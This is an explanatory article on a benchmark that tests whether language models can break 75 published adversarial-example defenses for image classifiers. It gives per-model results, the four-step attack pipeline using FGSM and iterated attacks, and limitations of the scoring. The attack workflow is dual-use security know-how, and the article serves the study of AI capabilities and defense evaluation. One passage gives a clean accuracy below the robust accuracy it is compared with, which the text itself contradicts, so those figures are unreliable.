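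Their benchmark contains 75 defenses for image classifiers. Of these, 51 are real research implementations from 46 papers. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 diverse defenses with public code and kept those they could get to run. The other 24 come from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyze.

The model can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST, and the benchmark measures the defense's accuracy on them. Carlini and colleagues prefer to plot this accuracy for all the defenses, but they also count how many defenses fall below half their clean accuracy. If the images are left unaltered, the average accuracy is 85.8%.

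General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps. The model first gets the classifier running, then makes it differentiable, then tries FGSM and finally extends FGSM to an iterated attack. The best results were:

| Model | Course defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 | 6 or 9 of 51 |
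| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 | 11 of 51 |

The paper gives both figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real code. The model did far better than either on the course versions, which suggests that messy code caused much of the difficulty. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the software library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

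Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real classifiers running and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and the iterated attack on 11. The failures in making classifiers differentiable and getting FGSM to work are more interesting because human evaluators have struggled with the same problems. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defense obfuscated its gradients, the model never found the right fix.

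These scores are from March 2025 and don't show what newer models can do. They also measure something easier than a full adaptive evaluation. An attack that lowers accuracy from 90% to 44%, just under half, counts as a success even if an expert could reach 0%. A sound defense, however, may never fall below half its clean accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, PGD training kept 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is more than half its clean accuracy (41.46%). If the collection includes sound defenses, the highest possible score is therefore below 51, but by an unknown amount.

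A better standard would be the strongest attack that experts have found for each defense. The defenses should be newer than the model's training data, so that the data can't include descriptions of the attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave their models published attack papers and saw little improvement, but a more capable model might make better use of them. The model should also have to work out what counts as an error, which was most of the problem in the case of DUCAT.

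If a model met this standard, its failed attacks would be stronger evidence that a defense is robust. Suppose that half of all new defenses are breakable. If a model breaks only 20% of the breakable ones, its failure against a new defense lowers the probability that the defense is breakable from 50% to 44%. If it breaks 95% of them, its failure lowers the probability to 5%.
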